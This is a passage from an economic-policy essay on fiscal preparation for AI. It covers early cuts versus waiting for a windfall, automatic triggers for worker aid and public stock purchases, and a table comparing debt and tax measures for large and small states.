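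The arguments for waiting depend on the windfall arriving and on the government collecting it, which is much more likely in the United States than in Italy or Kenya. A government that waits and gets no windfall has to make larger cuts, probably in a weak economy, whereas one that cuts unnecessarily can lower taxes later.

### Starting small and setting triggers

Dynan and colleagues suggest policies that would be useful in several AI outcomes and that a government could expand quickly, such as a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and modest purchases of shares through a public fund, rather than a single package. Waiting would let politicians target the problems that appear, but data arrive slowly, and much of the American debate about competition from China came after the damage was done. If AI's gains go mainly to a few owners, those owners may gain enough political power to block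 a later response.

They also suggest laws with automatic triggers. Help for workers could start when unemployment stays above a set level, and the government could buy stocks when capital's share of income passes a threshold. The unemployment trigger makes more sense than the stock trigger, because stock prices would probably rise well before the income statistics did, and the government would buy at peak prices. Both triggers would add to borrowing, so a government worried about its lenders should pair them with a source of revenue.

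Triggers could also settle part of the argument over early cuts. Congress could pass a tax increase now that takes effect in five years unless the debt ratio has started to fall. Lenders would know that taxes would rise if the boom didn't happen, and taxpayers would pay nothing extra if it did. But Congress has repeatedly cancelled automatic budget cuts before they took effect.

The right order for adopting protections depends heavily on a government's currency, because a large state whose central bank can stop a run on its debt has more time to build up several kinds.

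| Measure | Large state borrowing in its own currency | Smaller state borrowing in a currency it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer bonds | Lengthen gradually while the premium is low, and keep some short debt in case safe rates fall | High priority, starting with debt due within a year; borrow in local currency where lenders accept it |
| GDP-linked bonds | Sell a small, regular, standard issue to create a market | Use only with a cap on payments and an allowance for rebounds after slumps |
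| Stake in AI profits | Small and passive; save the gains instead of paying them out | Foreign shares, from existing reserves or pension savings, never with borrowed dollars |
| Consumption tax | Introduce one at a low rate, or reduce exemptions from an existing one | Improve collection first, which helps even if AI brings no growth |
| Tax on profits | Tax returns above what investors need | Limited, because companies can leave |
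| Smaller primary deficit | Start with 1 to 2 percent of GDP, with a trigger for more | First priority, because a windfall is less likely and a run can end in default |
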